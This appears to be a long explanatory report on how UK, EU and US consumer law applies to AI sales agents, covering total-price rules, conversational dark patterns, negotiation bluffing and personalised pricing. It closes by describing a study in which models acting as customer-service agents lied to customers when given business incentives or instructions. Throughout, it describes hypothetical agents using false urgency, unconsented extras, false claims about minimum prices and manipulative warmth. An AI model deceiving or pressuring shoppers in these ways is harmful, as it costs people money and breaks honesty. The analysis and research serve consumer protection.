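The CMA lets sellers withhold prices until they know enough to calculate the total, so an agent that lacks information does not have to guess. For example, it can ask for a postcode before quoting a price for a delivered mattress. Once the shopper gives the postcode, the agent must use it to include any unavoidable delivery charge in every price it quotes. This could make an agent more accurate than an advert, which has to suit everyone who reads it.

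But an agent that is free to wait could spend fifteen minutes discussing a shopper's back pain and recommending mattresses before it gives the correct total price. That would satisfy the total price duty, even though the shopper has put in as much effort as someone who is shown an extra fee late in the purchase. The wine experiment suggests that people who learn prices only at the end may choose more expensive products.

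### Haggling from £200 to £180

Suppose a British shop's agent offers a mattress for £200. The shopper bargains it down to £180, and the payment page then adds a compulsory £25 service fee.

| Stage | Price in the conversation | What the shopper would have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's opening offer | £200 | £225 |
| The agreed price | £180 | £205 |
| The payment page | £205 | £205 |

The shopper thinks they have saved £20 but ends up paying £5 more than the agent's opening offer. The bargaining did lower the total price, from £225 to £205, but the shopper couldn't know that. If the agent had opened with £225, the shopper might have pressed for a bigger discount or gone elsewhere.

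The agent has breached the duty twice, at £200 and again at £180. The correct total on the payment page doesn't cure either breach, just as the AA's correct final page didn't. The shop can't argue that it was unable to state a total while the price was changing, because the fee was £25 throughout. Even if the fee had been 12.5% of the agreed price, the agent could have recalculated it in every message.

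Saying "£180, plus our £25 service fee" would be far more honest, but it would not help the agent much because it still leaves out the total, like the AA's £350 with a separate £3 fee. "£205, including a £25 service fee" would comply. There is also a practical reason to require the total. Blake and colleagues cite a 1998 laboratory study in which students reacted less to a surcharge given as a percentage than to one given in dollars, apparently because the total was harder to work out. An agent that says "£180 plus 12.5%" would benefit from the same difficulty.

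The result would be the same if the shopper had been the first to say £180. The question "Would you take £180?" creates no duty for the seller, but an agent that replies "yes" adopts £180 as its own price and has to correct it if the real total is £205.

The rule bars only an increase that comes from a charge the seller left out, and doesn't limit what the shop may charge in total. The shop could open at £225 and settle at £205, fee included, and make the same money from this shopper if they still bought. It could also discount a stated total by any amount, because the CMA's guidance expressly allows individually negotiated discounts.

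If the CMA took action, the shop might have to refund the £25. The CMA ordered the AA to refund its booking fees so that customers would end up paying only the first advertised price. On that approach, the shopper would get the £180 deal they thought they had made.

In the United States, the FTC's rule would clearly apply if the shopper were haggling over a hotel room. For a mattress, the FTC would have to show under section 5 that reasonable buyers would take "$180" to mean the whole price, which should not be hard. A state could also use its own law on hidden fees.

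### Easy to check, with some hard edges

The duty to show the total price first is the easiest to test of the doctrines covered so far. A program can compare every price the agent quoted with the total of the charges that applied at that moment. It can also check a price before the agent sends it, which no shop could do with a human salesperson.

The program can't always determine whether a charge is mandatory. It can look up whether the checkout lets customers remove a fee, but not whether removing it is realistic. The CMA also expects sellers to include some charges that most but not all customers pay, such as scaffolding for solar panels, if leaving them out would mislead. Suppose a mattress shop offers free collection from a warehouse 200 miles away. Its delivery charge is technically optional, but most of its customers can't realistically avoid it. Somebody has to decide how far away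 the warehouse must be before delivery counts as mandatory.

It can also be unclear whether the agent has given a price. If a shopper says "I can't go above £200" and the agent replies "we can work with that", the agent has not named a figure, but the shopper will reasonably expect to pay no more than £200 in total. A court might treat the reply as indicating a price, or it might apply the general rules on misleading statements instead. It is similarly unclear whether "most people spend a couple of hundred" gives a price, since it describes other customers but sounds much like a quote.

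Showing the total price is also difficult when an order has several items. If a £5 delivery charge applies once per order, adding it to each of four products would overstate the cost. The CMA suggests a running total that stays visible as the customer shops. A chat window could display one beside the conversation, but a voice agent would have to repeat the total aloud whenever the order changed, which customers may find tiresome.

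Speech also makes it harder to judge whether a disclosure is clear. FTC staff expect a spoken disclosure to be at a volume, speed and cadence that ordinary consumers can easily hear and understand. If a voice agent says "one-eighty" warmly and slowly, then rushes through "two hundred and five including fees", the transcript would look compliant, so an inspector would have to listen to the recording.

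## Dark patterns in conversation

An AI sales agent can state the correct total price in every message and still sell people things they don't want. Dark patterns offer several ways of doing this, and the law treats them differently depending on what is wrong with them:

- **False statements**, such as a countdown timer on an offer that doesn't end, or "only two left" when the warehouse is full.
- **Missing consent**, such as a paid extra that the seller has already ticked.
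- **Pressure and obstruction without any falsehood**, such as asking repeatedly, making people feel guilty for refusing, or making it tedious to cancel.

Studies that count legal and illegal dark patterns together can make lawbreaking look almost universal. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, cites one that found dark patterns in 95% of 240 popular apps, averaging seven per app. Its researchers counted any design that seemed to benefit the system instead of the user, including many legal ones. Another team searched 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 dark patterns, but only 183 of the sites, under 2%, engaged in deceptive practices.

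In experiments published in 2021, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that even mild dark patterns made people significantly more likely to take up dubious services, Dickinson reports. Less educated people were particularly susceptible, which is a problem for British and EU law because its usual standard is a reasonably well-informed buyer. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well. A law that banned only false statements would miss obstruction, which doesn't require one.

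### False urgency

Emma largely won on "was" prices, but a High Court order of 22 May 2026 confirmed that its countdown timers and "high demand" messages had broken the law. Emma promised the court not to give shoppers a false impression that they need to act quickly. It also agreed to monitor its compliance and report to the CMA. Breaking these promises could put it in contempt of court. It paid no fine because the case fell under the CMA's older powers.

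False deadlines are easier to prove than false discounts because an inspector can wait for the deadline to pass. To show that a "was" price is false, the CMA may need to know what the seller believed about its customers. A study of 11,000 shopping sites found 140 with deceptive timers, where the offer was still valid after the timer ran out.

Suppose an AI sales agent writes, "This £750 price ends tonight," and the price is the same tomorrow. In the United States this is an easy deception case because the claim is express and false. In Britain it is a misleading action, and it may also fall under the schedule of practices that are always unfair, which includes rushing buyers by falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. A seller might try to avoid these rules by charging £755 the next day and adding a free pillow, but Emma's promises rule out "limited time" offers when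 a substantially similar deal follows.

An agent that says "I wouldn't leave it too long" is harder to assess. It gives no deadline, but a reasonable shopper may take it to mean that the price will rise or that stock is low. If neither is true, the agent has probably misled them. A language model can produce this line without being asked to, because salespeople often say it. That wouldn't excuse the seller in America, where a design can be unlawful even if it misleads people by accident.

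A seller can largely prevent false claims of urgency by letting its agent mention urgency only when the sales system supplies an end date or a stock count. The agent can legally tell a customer that a sale ends on Sunday if that is true.

### Extras without consent

The appliance retailer Marks Electrical automatically added one or both of two paid services to many customers' orders: taking away and recycling the old appliance, and unwrapping the new one and removing the packaging. British regulations from 2013 forbid charging for extras like these without the customer's express consent, and failing to untick a box doesn't count as consent.

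The CMA fined Marks Electrical £1.2 million, reduced to £720,000 on settlement, and ordered it to refund around £600,000 to nearly 40,000 customers, or about £15 each, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The company had stopped the practice as soon as the CMA opened its investigation. The CMA didn't have to show that the website had deceived anyone, or that customers didn't want their old washing machines taken away. Lewis Silkin points out that regulators can often find such cases by going through a checkout, without first asking the seller for much information.

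In a chat, the equivalent of a pre-ticked box might be an agent saying, "I've added removal of your old fridge for £15, just say if you don't want it." This is easier to notice than a ticked box, but the agent is still treating silence as agreement. It should ask whether the shopper wants the service and add it only if they say yes.

A shopper's yes can also be ambiguous. An agent might write, "Shall I book Tuesday, add fridge removal for £15 and email your receipt?" If the shopper replies "Tuesday's great", they have agreed to a delivery date and perhaps nothing else. Said to a voice agent, "yeah, go on" can mean "buy it" or "keep talking". American regulators have dealt with a similar problem on screens. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, settled an FTC case about an interface that allegedly led players, many of them children, to buy things unintentionally by pressing a single button.

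The safest approach is for the agent to ask about each paid extra separately. An inspector could then check the transcript for a clear yes to every item on the bill.

### Guilt, nagging and obstruction

Suppose a shopper declines a £40 mattress protector, and the agent replies, "No problem, though most parents do like to keep a child's mattress clean." If that is true, the agent has made the shopper feel slightly negligent without lying or adding anything to the order.

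This isn't deceptive under American law, which doesn't forbid merely annoying people. It would also be hard to call unfair, because the shopper can ignore it. In Britain and the EU, an enforcer would need to show that the practice was aggressive, but one remark about a mattress protector is very unlikely to significantly limit anyone's freedom to choose.

British and EU law both ban one appeal to guilt outright. A trader may not explicitly tell consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. If an AI agent says it will be in trouble with its manager unless the customer buys, the seller might argue that the ban doesn't apply because software has no job. But the agent's statement would then be false, so the seller could be liable for misleading the customer instead.

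Asking again after a refusal is closer to deception. Dickinson's example is an Instagram prompt to turn on notifications that offers only "Not Now" and "OK", and reappears after the user chooses "Not Now". He considers this borderline under American law. Such a prompt becomes deceptive if a reasonable user would conclude that an optional step is compulsory. An agent could give that impression by replying to a second refusal with "Before we get to payment, let's sort out your mattress protector."

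The British schedule also bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by phone, email or other remote media. That ban would be a good basis for a case against an agent that keeps messaging a shopper for days after they leave. It is less clear how it applies within a conversation that the shopper started and can end.

A complete ban on asking again after a refusal would make bargaining impossible. If a shopper refuses a mattress at £750 and the agent offers it for £720, the agent has asked again, but the shopper is probably pleased. A sensible rule would stop the agent from repeating an offer but allow it to make a better one. The improvement would have to be large enough to matter to a reasonable buyer, because otherwise the agent could keep nagging by cutting the price by 50p each time.

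Obstruction usually happens when a customer tries to leave. Dickinson calls the multi-step process for cancelling Amazon's Prime subscription an especially prominent example, and the FTC has challenged Amazon over Prime. An AI agent could obstruct customers much more politely by asking why they want to cancel, sympathising, offering a discount, suggesting a pause and then asking whether they are sure. Each message would look like good service. An inspector could compare the number of messages it takes to cancel with the number it took to sign up.

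### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would deal with pressure more directly. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the existing bans on misleading and aggressive practices and add rules on dark patterns, among other things.

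The proposed rules are not yet binding. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert reactions, cites a timetable under which the whole act would be binding by 2030 at the latest. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) reports that companies could face fines of up to 6% of their global turnover under a separate enforcement proposal.

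Article 10, the general ban, would forbid traders to design, organise or operate an online interface so that it is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise to materially distort their economic behaviour. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, the wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which is much narrower. Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers. Article 10 would therefore apply to a mattress shop that sells from its own website, which Article 25 does not cover.

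It is less clear which law would govern a marketplace. The new act is supposed to give way to the Digital Services Act where the two overlap. But Article 25 of the Digital Services Act gives way to the old directive, and under the proposal, references to that directive would be read as references to the new act. Read literally, each law could defer to the other. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, says in the commentary *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the relationship needs clarifying.

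Article 10 also refers to a blacklist of designs that would be unfair in all circumstances, so an enforcer wouldn't have to prove their effect on the average consumer. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* puts the proposal's full list of banned practices at 62 entries, including ten dark patterns. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists the ten from a draft leaked shortly before publication. The table adds an example of how an AI sales agent might use each one.

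| Pattern in the leaked draft | What the agent might do | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| False or unfounded claims about availability or popularity | Say "only two left" when the warehouse is full | Falsehood |
| Wrongly suggesting there is no alternative | Say "you'll need premium delivery" when standard is available | Falsehood |
| Notifications that falsely imply someone has contacted the user | Announce "a message from your sleep adviser" that is really an advert | Falsehood |
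| Hiding prices or automatic renewal terms | Offer a free trial of a care plan without mentioning that it renews at £5 a month | Missing information |
| Preselected options that add products or quantities | Put two pillows in the basket unasked | Missing consent |
| Confusing double negatives | Ask "do you not want to go without cover?" | Unclear consent |
| Repeated low-stock notices during checkout | Add "still only two left" to every message | Pressure |
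| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | Ask "are you sure you want to leave your child's mattress unprotected?" | Pressure |
| Constant pressure to change a choice already made | Bring up the mattress protector for the fourth time | Pressure |
| Making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up | Ask five questions before cancelling a plan that took one "yes" to start | Obstruction |

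The last four rows would change the law most, because the agent could do everything they list without saying anything false. True low-stock notices presumably count, since the draft lists false ones separately. According to accounts of the published proposal, its blacklist still covers presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision.

When the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, presented the act, her example of a dark pattern was a false claim that only five items were left (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). Existing law already forbids lying about stock, so this is a poor example of what the proposal adds.

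### Is a conversation an "online interface"?

Article 10 applies to AI sales agents only if their conversations count as part of an online interface. A seller could argue that the interface includes the chat window, with its buttons and menus, but not the agent's words.

That argument is probably wrong for a chat agent on a shop's website. Article 10 covers how a trader operates an interface as well as how it designs one, and the agent's replies are most of what the interface does. Elsewhere the proposal treats conversation as a design feature, since its rules on addictive design cover certain interactions with AI alongside autoplay and endless scrolling. It also has rules for software that can conclude contracts for consumers, which would apply to a retailer's own shopping assistant, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). These rules don't settle what "online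 interface" means, but they make it unlikely that the Commission overlooked AI agents.

A voice agent that answers an ordinary phone line is a more doubtful case, since the customer may never see a screen or go online. The bans on misleading and aggressive practices would still apply to the call. Article 29 might also apply, because it forbids any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. An enforcer could try to use it against a seller that removed the nagging from its website and had a phone agent do it instead.

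*Policy Brief DFA* (2026), an academic paper from the DSA Observatory, called for the law's basic definition of a commercial practice to include every influence, design and interaction that people encounter online. Whether the agent's words were part of an interface would then matter much less, though a phone call might still fall outside the definition.

### Is "manipulate" too vague to enforce?

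Sellers can reasonably object that a ban on manipulation leaves it unclear what they may do, because much ordinary selling also bypasses people's judgement. A company that could be fined 6% of its turnover for breaking the ban might make its agent too cautious to be useful.

Domínguez de Olazábal argues that the blacklist sets clear boundaries. She accepts that existing law already forbids dark patterns in many cases, but says they kept spreading because regulators had to prove unfairness through complicated legal assessments. With a blacklist, regulators would only have to prove that the seller used a blacklisted design.

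This is a good answer for some entries, because anyone reading a transcript can see whether the agent added two pillows without asking. Other entries are nearly as vague as the general ban. The draft doesn't say how many requests amount to "constant" pressure, or how much harder cancelling has to be to be disproportionate. Still, the number of times an agent asked is much easier to argue about than what happened in the shopper's mind, and a regulator could publish a limit.

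Sellers may also find new techniques that aren't on the directive's blacklist. Only the EU's legislature can now add to that list, but the proposal would let the Commission add dark patterns. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this will probably lead to a familiar legal dispute, because the Commission may not use such powers to change the essential elements of a law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, not just the digital part. This would help with AI agents in particular, because the Commission could then ban a new sales tactic on phone calls as well as in chat windows.

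The blacklist doesn't cover warmth. Suppose an agent spends half an hour sympathising with a shopper about their divorce and empty new flat, remembers their cat's name, and then writes, "You deserve a proper night's sleep. Shall we order this one?" The agent hasn't lied, and it has asked for consent once. Human salespeople do this all the time, and many customers enjoy it.

Current law covers little of this kind of selling. "I sleep on this mattress myself" would be a false statement. Undue influence requires the seller to exploit a position of power over the customer. That might describe an agent that a lonely person has talked to every day for months, but hardly one they met half an hour ago. Goodwin's *From Dark Patterns to Fair Play* notes that the EU's AI Act places minimal duties on chatbots and customer service assistants unless they engage in explicitly manipulative practices. A case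 against the friendly agent would probably depend on what counts as manipulation.

An enforcer might be able to use the shopper's divorce as evidence of vulnerability. When a practice targets vulnerable consumers, EU law requires it to be judged from their point of view. The proposal would extend the legal description of vulnerability to people affected by a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent divorce could well be serious enough, though a bad day at work presumably isn't. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that anybody's circumstances can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied, because ordinary loneliness, exhaustion or money trouble can also change how people respond to sales pressure. A separate article restricts personalised prices for vulnerable people.

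The transcript alone probably wouldn't show whether the agent was being kind or manipulative, since both could produce the same words. The seller's instructions would be better evidence, especially if they told the agent to befriend lonely customers before recommending anything expensive. But the seller may never have written such an instruction. Dickinson warns that companies that test several designs and keep the one that sells the most can end up with one that works because it confuses people. A company could choose a warmer agent in the same way, without knowing why it sells more.

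Suppose a seller randomly assigns customers to a friendly agent or a neutral one, and the friendly agent sells 20% more mattresses. Comparing return rates could help explain the difference. If the friendly agent's customers return their mattresses no more often, they were probably happy with what they bought. If they return them far more often, the agent's friendliness probably led some people to buy mattresses they didn't want.

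## Bluffing, bargaining and personalised prices

A warm agent can sell people things without saying anything false, but in haggling people half expect the negotiator to say things that aren't true. A used-car seller insists that they couldn't take less than £5,000, then takes £4,600, and the buyer feels pleased rather than deceived. How much of this bluffing may an AI sales agent do for a shop?

### What lawyers may bluff about

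American lawyers have an unusually explicit rule on bluffing. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules forbids a lawyer to knowingly make "a false statement of material fact or law" to a third person. Under Comment 2 to the rule, which PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* quotes, "generally accepted conventions in negotiation" mean that people ordinarily don't take certain statements as statements of material fact. Its examples include estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept.

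The law firm Herrick (2016) concludes that a lawyer may "puff, bluff, embellish" about a client's settlement terms. The reason, according to the Texas version of the comment reproduced in Legal Ethics Texas' *Ethics Question of the Month July 2020* (2020), is that the other side may see a party's supposed intentions "merely as negotiating positions".

The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must Lawyers Always Tell the Truth Even When Negotiating Settlement Agreements* (2024) describes an ethics committee's example of a lawyer who misstates a cost that will actually be only $20 per employee. That is a false statement of material fact, whereas a false statement about willingness to compromise typically isn't.

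According to the comments that Washington Courts publish, a lawyer can also break the rule by affirming someone else's statement that the lawyer knows is false, or by making a statement that is partly true but misleading. An AI agent could easily do the first, for example by replying "pretty much" to a shopper who says "I suppose everyone pays £900?" when the agent knows that some pay less.

The distinction makes practical sense because a buyer can test a negotiating position by pushing back, but cannot check what the seller paid for the goods, what other customers paid or whether a rival bidder exists.

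### Does the tolerance extend to shops?

Consumer law tolerates obvious exaggeration, but there are good reasons to doubt that it also lets a shop bluff like a lawyer.

Comment 2 depends on conventions that both sides know. Two lawyers negotiating a settlement know them, and so do most people buying a used car. Someone who buys mattresses from shops with fixed prices may never have haggled over one. A "Make us an Offer" button shows them that the price is negotiable, but not which of the agent's statements they should disbelieve.

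The lawyers' rule is also narrower than consumer law. It covers only statements that the lawyer knows are false, as The Law for Lawyers Today points out. A shop can break British or American consumer law by misleading customers unknowingly.

Shoppers bluff too. People say their budget is £700 when they would pay £850, and no regulator pursues them. If only the shop has to be honest, it will lose money to good liars, but it can protect itself by setting a minimum price and refusing to go below it. Shoppers have no comparable protection because they can't see that minimum.

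The hardest claim to classify is "I can't go below £800." A human salesperson who says this usually means "won't", but it may be literally true of an AI agent, because the seller can set a minimum that the agent cannot override. Shoppers might therefore take the claim more literally from an agent, much as they would believe a website that gave a minimum order of £20. If the real minimum is £700, a shopper who believes the agent may pay up to £100 more than necessary.

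In Britain, a false claim that the agent can't go lower would probably be a misleading action, because it affects the terms on which people buy. In the United States, it depends on whether a reasonable shopper would believe the claim. A shopper has good reason to doubt it if the agent has already called £850 its lowest price and then offered £820. The seller can avoid the issue by having the agent say "I'm not offering less than £800", which is just as firm but makes no claim about what the agent is able to do.

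Here are ten lines that an agent might use to sell a mattress. The last column is based on the general British and American tests for misleading consumers, not on decided cases.

| Line | What would make it false | Would the false version be unlawful? |
|---|---|---|
| "How about £950?" | Nothing, since it is an offer | No, but £950 must include mandatory charges in Britain |
| "It's a lovely mattress for the money." | Nothing an inspector could check | Very unlikely |
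| "I'd say it's worth £1,000." | The seller's own valuation is much lower | Possibly, if shoppers rely on the agent's expertise |
| "I'm not offering less than £800." | The seller already plans to accept less | Probably not |
| "I can't go below £800." | The minimum is £700 | Probably in Britain, less clear in America |
| "Most people pay £900." | Half or fewer paid that | Yes |
| "Someone else has offered £850 for it." | Nobody has | Yes |
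| "It costs us £780." | It costs the shop £400 | Yes |
| "There are only two left." | The warehouse is full | Yes |
| "My manager approved this just for you." | No manager did, or everyone gets the same price | Yes |

An AI sales agent's claim that "most people pay £900" for a mattress could be true and still mislead. For example, 70% of customers might pay the listed £900 without asking for a discount, while nearly everyone who haggles pays about £780. A shopper who is haggling will probably take "most people" to mean people like them. The claim can also become true if the agent repeats it until most shoppers stop haggling and pay £900.

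A sales agent that says "My manager approved this just for you" is claiming that a person approved the price and that other customers don't get it. Both claims are easy to check. US courts have dealt with claims like the second since at least 1937, when the Supreme Court ruled against a publisher that falsely told buyers it had "specially selected" them to receive free books and that they were getting a reduced price.

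### When an opening offer implies a usual price

A high opening offer isn't a lie, however far it exceeds what the seller would accept. The legal risk comes from what the offer implies about other people's prices.

If an agent answers "How much is this mattress?" with "It's £950", most shoppers will assume that £950 is the price for everyone. If it says "I'll start at £950, make me an offer", they will understand that £950 is an opening bid. A seller that wants to open high is therefore safer if its agent first makes clear that the price is negotiable.

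That protection disappears if the agent later describes its opening offer as a normal price. Suppose it opens at £950, settles at £780 and adds, "That's £170 off!" The £950 is now a reference price, so it has to be genuine. An offer that one person saw for three minutes is very unlikely to qualify under the FTC's guides. In 1965 the Supreme Court described falsely claiming that a product usually sells for more as a long-standing deceptive practice, even if the buyer gets their money's worth. The agent could truthfully say that it has come down £170 from its first offer, although it would do better not to present this as a saving.

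Repeating an opening price doesn't automatically make it genuine. An agent that opens at £950 with every customer for six months has offered the mattress at that price, but if almost nobody pays it, the same doubts arise as with Emma's full prices. The seller would also find it awkward to claim that it honestly believed in a price it had programmed the agent to abandon.

### What is the usual price if everyone pays a different one?

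Haggling and personalised pricing both give people different prices for the same product, so there may be no usual price to compare with.

For example, five shoppers pay £720, £760, £800, £850 and £900 for the same mattress, which has no listed price. The average is £806, which none of them paid. Tests that count days don't work, because no price was open to the public for any length of time. Canada's volume test does work, because it only requires that more than half of buyers paid a given price or more. The highest price that passes is £800, which three of the five paid or exceeded.

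That figure would be useful to every buyer, but the seller has no reason to show it to all of them. Its agent could truthfully tell the £720 shopper that most people pay £800 or more, while giving no warning to the £900 shopper, who pays the most.

The phrase "just for you" can also mislead when prices are personalised. It is accurate if an algorithm chose the price for one shopper, but the shopper will probably take it to mean a favour, even though the price might be higher than anyone else's.

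### What the new pricing laws require

Since November 2025, **New York** has required sellers to disclose when an algorithm sets a price using a consumer's personal data (New York State Senate, *Section 349-A Pricing*, 2025). The disclosure must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" and must accompany every such offer, in the same medium and at the same time. An agent that makes six personalised offers must therefore give the disclosure six times.

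The law defines personal data as any data that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. This probably includes what a logged-in shopper types to the agent, though the law doesn't mention conversations. The law also requires easily visible "lettering", which a voice agent on the phone can't provide. Swant reported in January that state officials largely declined to explain how the law applies to new kinds of AI commerce, such as prices that one agent sends to another without a human seeing them.

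The law exempts insurers, many financial institutions and certain discounts for existing subscribers. The attorney general must first send the seller a letter that gives it time to fix the problem. Only a seller that continues after that can face a penalty, of up to $1,000 per violation.

In June 2026 New York's legislature voted to replace the notice with a ban. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would stop sellers from using an algorithm and personal data to offer different customers different prices. It exempts certain discounts, such as those offered to loyalty scheme members or to people who identify themselves as teachers or veterans, and those based on a customer's past purchases from the same seller. The seller would have to disclose the conditions and give the discount to everyone who meets them.

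The bill defines a reference price as the full amount, including mandatory fees but not taxes, that the seller has openly and actively offered to the public for a reasonably substantial and recent period. The definition closely follows the FTC's guides, which the bill cites. A seller that takes its exempt discounts off a reference price must therefore already have offered that price to the public.

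Read literally, the bill could also ban automated haggling. A shopper's counteroffer of $700 is data linked to that shopper, and the agent uses it to set a price that other shoppers may not get. Legislators probably had browsing history and income in mind, and the attorney general could clarify this in regulations. A human salesperson who judged the same shopper by their clothes would not be using an algorithm. The bill sets penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026).

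New York City's council approved a ban on surveillance pricing by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). Seattle had enacted one in October.

The **New Jersey** Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026), in the version a committee approved on 28 June, bars sellers from using personal data to set or vary prices, but only for groceries and household goods. It covers toiletries, cleaning products, pet food and most food, but not restaurant meals, mattresses or fridges.

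A seller may still charge different prices to reflect reasonable differences in cost, or give genuine discounts to broad groups on public, uniform conditions. Loyalty schemes are still allowed if joining is voluntary and every member gets the same terms. A discount isn't genuine if the seller set the higher price only so that it could reduce it later. The act's definition of a price also covers hypothetical discounts, so an agent that says "I could do $9 if you bought two" has stated a price.

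The governor signed the act on 23 July, and it takes effect on 1 August 2027. Skadden (2026) notes that it is the first state law on personalised pricing that lets consumers sue, so sellers can face claims even if a regulator doesn't act.

The FTC proposed a nationwide disclosure policy in August. In its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), the agency accepts that Congress hasn't given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright. Where consumers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, it wants sellers to disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for personalising it, and the types of data involved. It considers sellers that omit these disclosures likely to be breaking section 5 of the FTC Act.

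Telling someone only that they have a "specially selected" price would not be enough. New York's compulsory sentence may not be enough either, because it doesn't explain what data the seller used or why. A seller would probably do enough by stating clearly, as in the FTC's example, that it based the price on the customer's estimated willingness to pay, using their previous purchases through the same account.

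The proposal is harder to apply to haggling, since shoppers who bargain don't expect everyone to pay the same, though they do have expectations about why prices differ. A shopper who gets an agent down to $780 may think they bargained well, when the seller had used data about their income to set a minimum price of $780 for them and $700 for other people. The FTC warns that misleading people about the basis for a personalised price can be deceptive, so the seller would probably have to disclose how it set the minimum.

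The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0, and the comment period ran until 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). Even a final statement would not be binding, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation of existing law in each case.

Article 13 of the European Union's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban personalised prices based on profiling (automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour) only if they are "reasonably likely to cause harm" and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. This would leave many vulnerable people unprotected on ordinary web pages. An AI sales agent is more likely to have information about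 a consumer's age or vulnerability, because people tell it about their lives.

These rules give very different results for the same sale. For example, an agent normally sells a fridge for 500. A logged-in shopper mentions that their old one failed last night, so the agent sets their price at 560.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | May the seller charge 560? |
|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure law | In force | Yes, with the compulsory sentence |
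| New York state ban | Passed by the legislature, unsigned in mid-November | No |
| New Jersey act | Takes effect in August 2027 | Yes, because a fridge isn't a grocery |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed | Yes, if it discloses the personalisation, its basis and the data |
| EU Article 13 | Proposed | Yes, unless it knows the shopper is vulnerable and the price is likely to cause harm |

The consumer advocate Elliott (2026), in *The price on your screen is fiction*, supports disclosure because a company's written admission that it charged someone more becomes evidence for prosecutors and private lawyers. A duty to disclose the basis for a price might also stop the worst cases without a ban, since few sellers would want their agent to write, "This costs 60 more because you told us your fridge broke". It would do much less about prices based on more ordinary data, because people often ignore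 notices.

### Who gains from individual prices?

Personalised prices can help people who would otherwise buy nothing. Suppose a shop pays £500 for each mattress and has two customers, one willing to pay £900 and the other £600. If it must set a single price, it does best at £900, making £400 from one sale rather than £200 from two sales at £600. If it can charge each customer a different price, it can sell to both and make up to £500. The second customer gets a mattress, and the first is no worse off.

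But the result changes if the second customer would pay £750. The best single price is then £750, which earns the shop £500 from two sales. Individual prices of £900 and £750 would earn it £650, but the extra £150 would come entirely from the first customer, and both customers would have bought a mattress at the single price anyway.

Real sellers don't know exactly what each customer would pay, and most have competitors. The limited research that the FTC reviews suggests that personalised pricing is likely to raise profits, that some consumers gain while others lose, and that consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated. In one model the FTC cites, consumers can be worse off when only some companies personalise prices than when all or none do. That could happen if large retailers adopt capable AI agents before small retailers do.

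Redmond (2026) reports in *Proposed NJ surveillance pricing ban gets mixed feedback* that business groups warned New Jersey's ban could reduce discounts and raise baseline prices. The first mattress example shows how this could happen. The exceptions for public discounts and loyalty schemes answer part of the complaint, but they don't help a shopper who can't afford the listed price and belongs to no eligible group. Opponents of personalised pricing, such as the privacy organisation EPIC in *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026), argue that it makes goods less affordable, worsens discounts and can discriminate by characteristics such as race.

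Individual prices are most appealing if richer people pay more and poorer people pay less, but sellers look for willingness to pay, which isn't the same as wealth. The FTC's examples of troubling prices include a hotel that charges a guest more because they are travelling to a funeral, and a shop that charges a customer more for a security camera because they were recently the victim of a crime. These people would pay more because they are desperate or frightened, and an AI sales agent could similarly charge a customer more after hearing that their fridge is broken.

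Haggling with a common minimum price avoids some of this. If the agent would accept £700 from anyone, a shopper who pays £850 at least had the same chance as everyone else to pay less. But that chance is worth most to people who are confident, have time and know they can ask. A customer who can afford only £600 still can't buy the product, while a wealthy customer who likes haggling can get the lowest price.

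## What experiments show about AI agents as sellers and buyers

An AI sales agent that haggles can lie about costs, rival buyers and its own minimum price. Researchers have studied whether models can deceive people, whether they do so when a business merely wants them to make money, and whether buyers pay more as a result. Much evidence now shows when models deceive, but very little shows how much money human shoppers lose as a result.

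### Lying on request and lying for profit

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer service agents on a benchmark called KnownLieBench. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question about what a customer was owed, such as whether company policy entitled the customer to a refund to their card. They scored only the cases where the model answered correctly, so ignorance couldn't explain a later false denial.

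The model then dealt with a simulated customer. In some runs it had a business reason to refuse, such as keeping the money in the company, but no instruction to lie. In others, it had instructions to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation. The table shows how often seven of the models lied to customers who started out distrustful.

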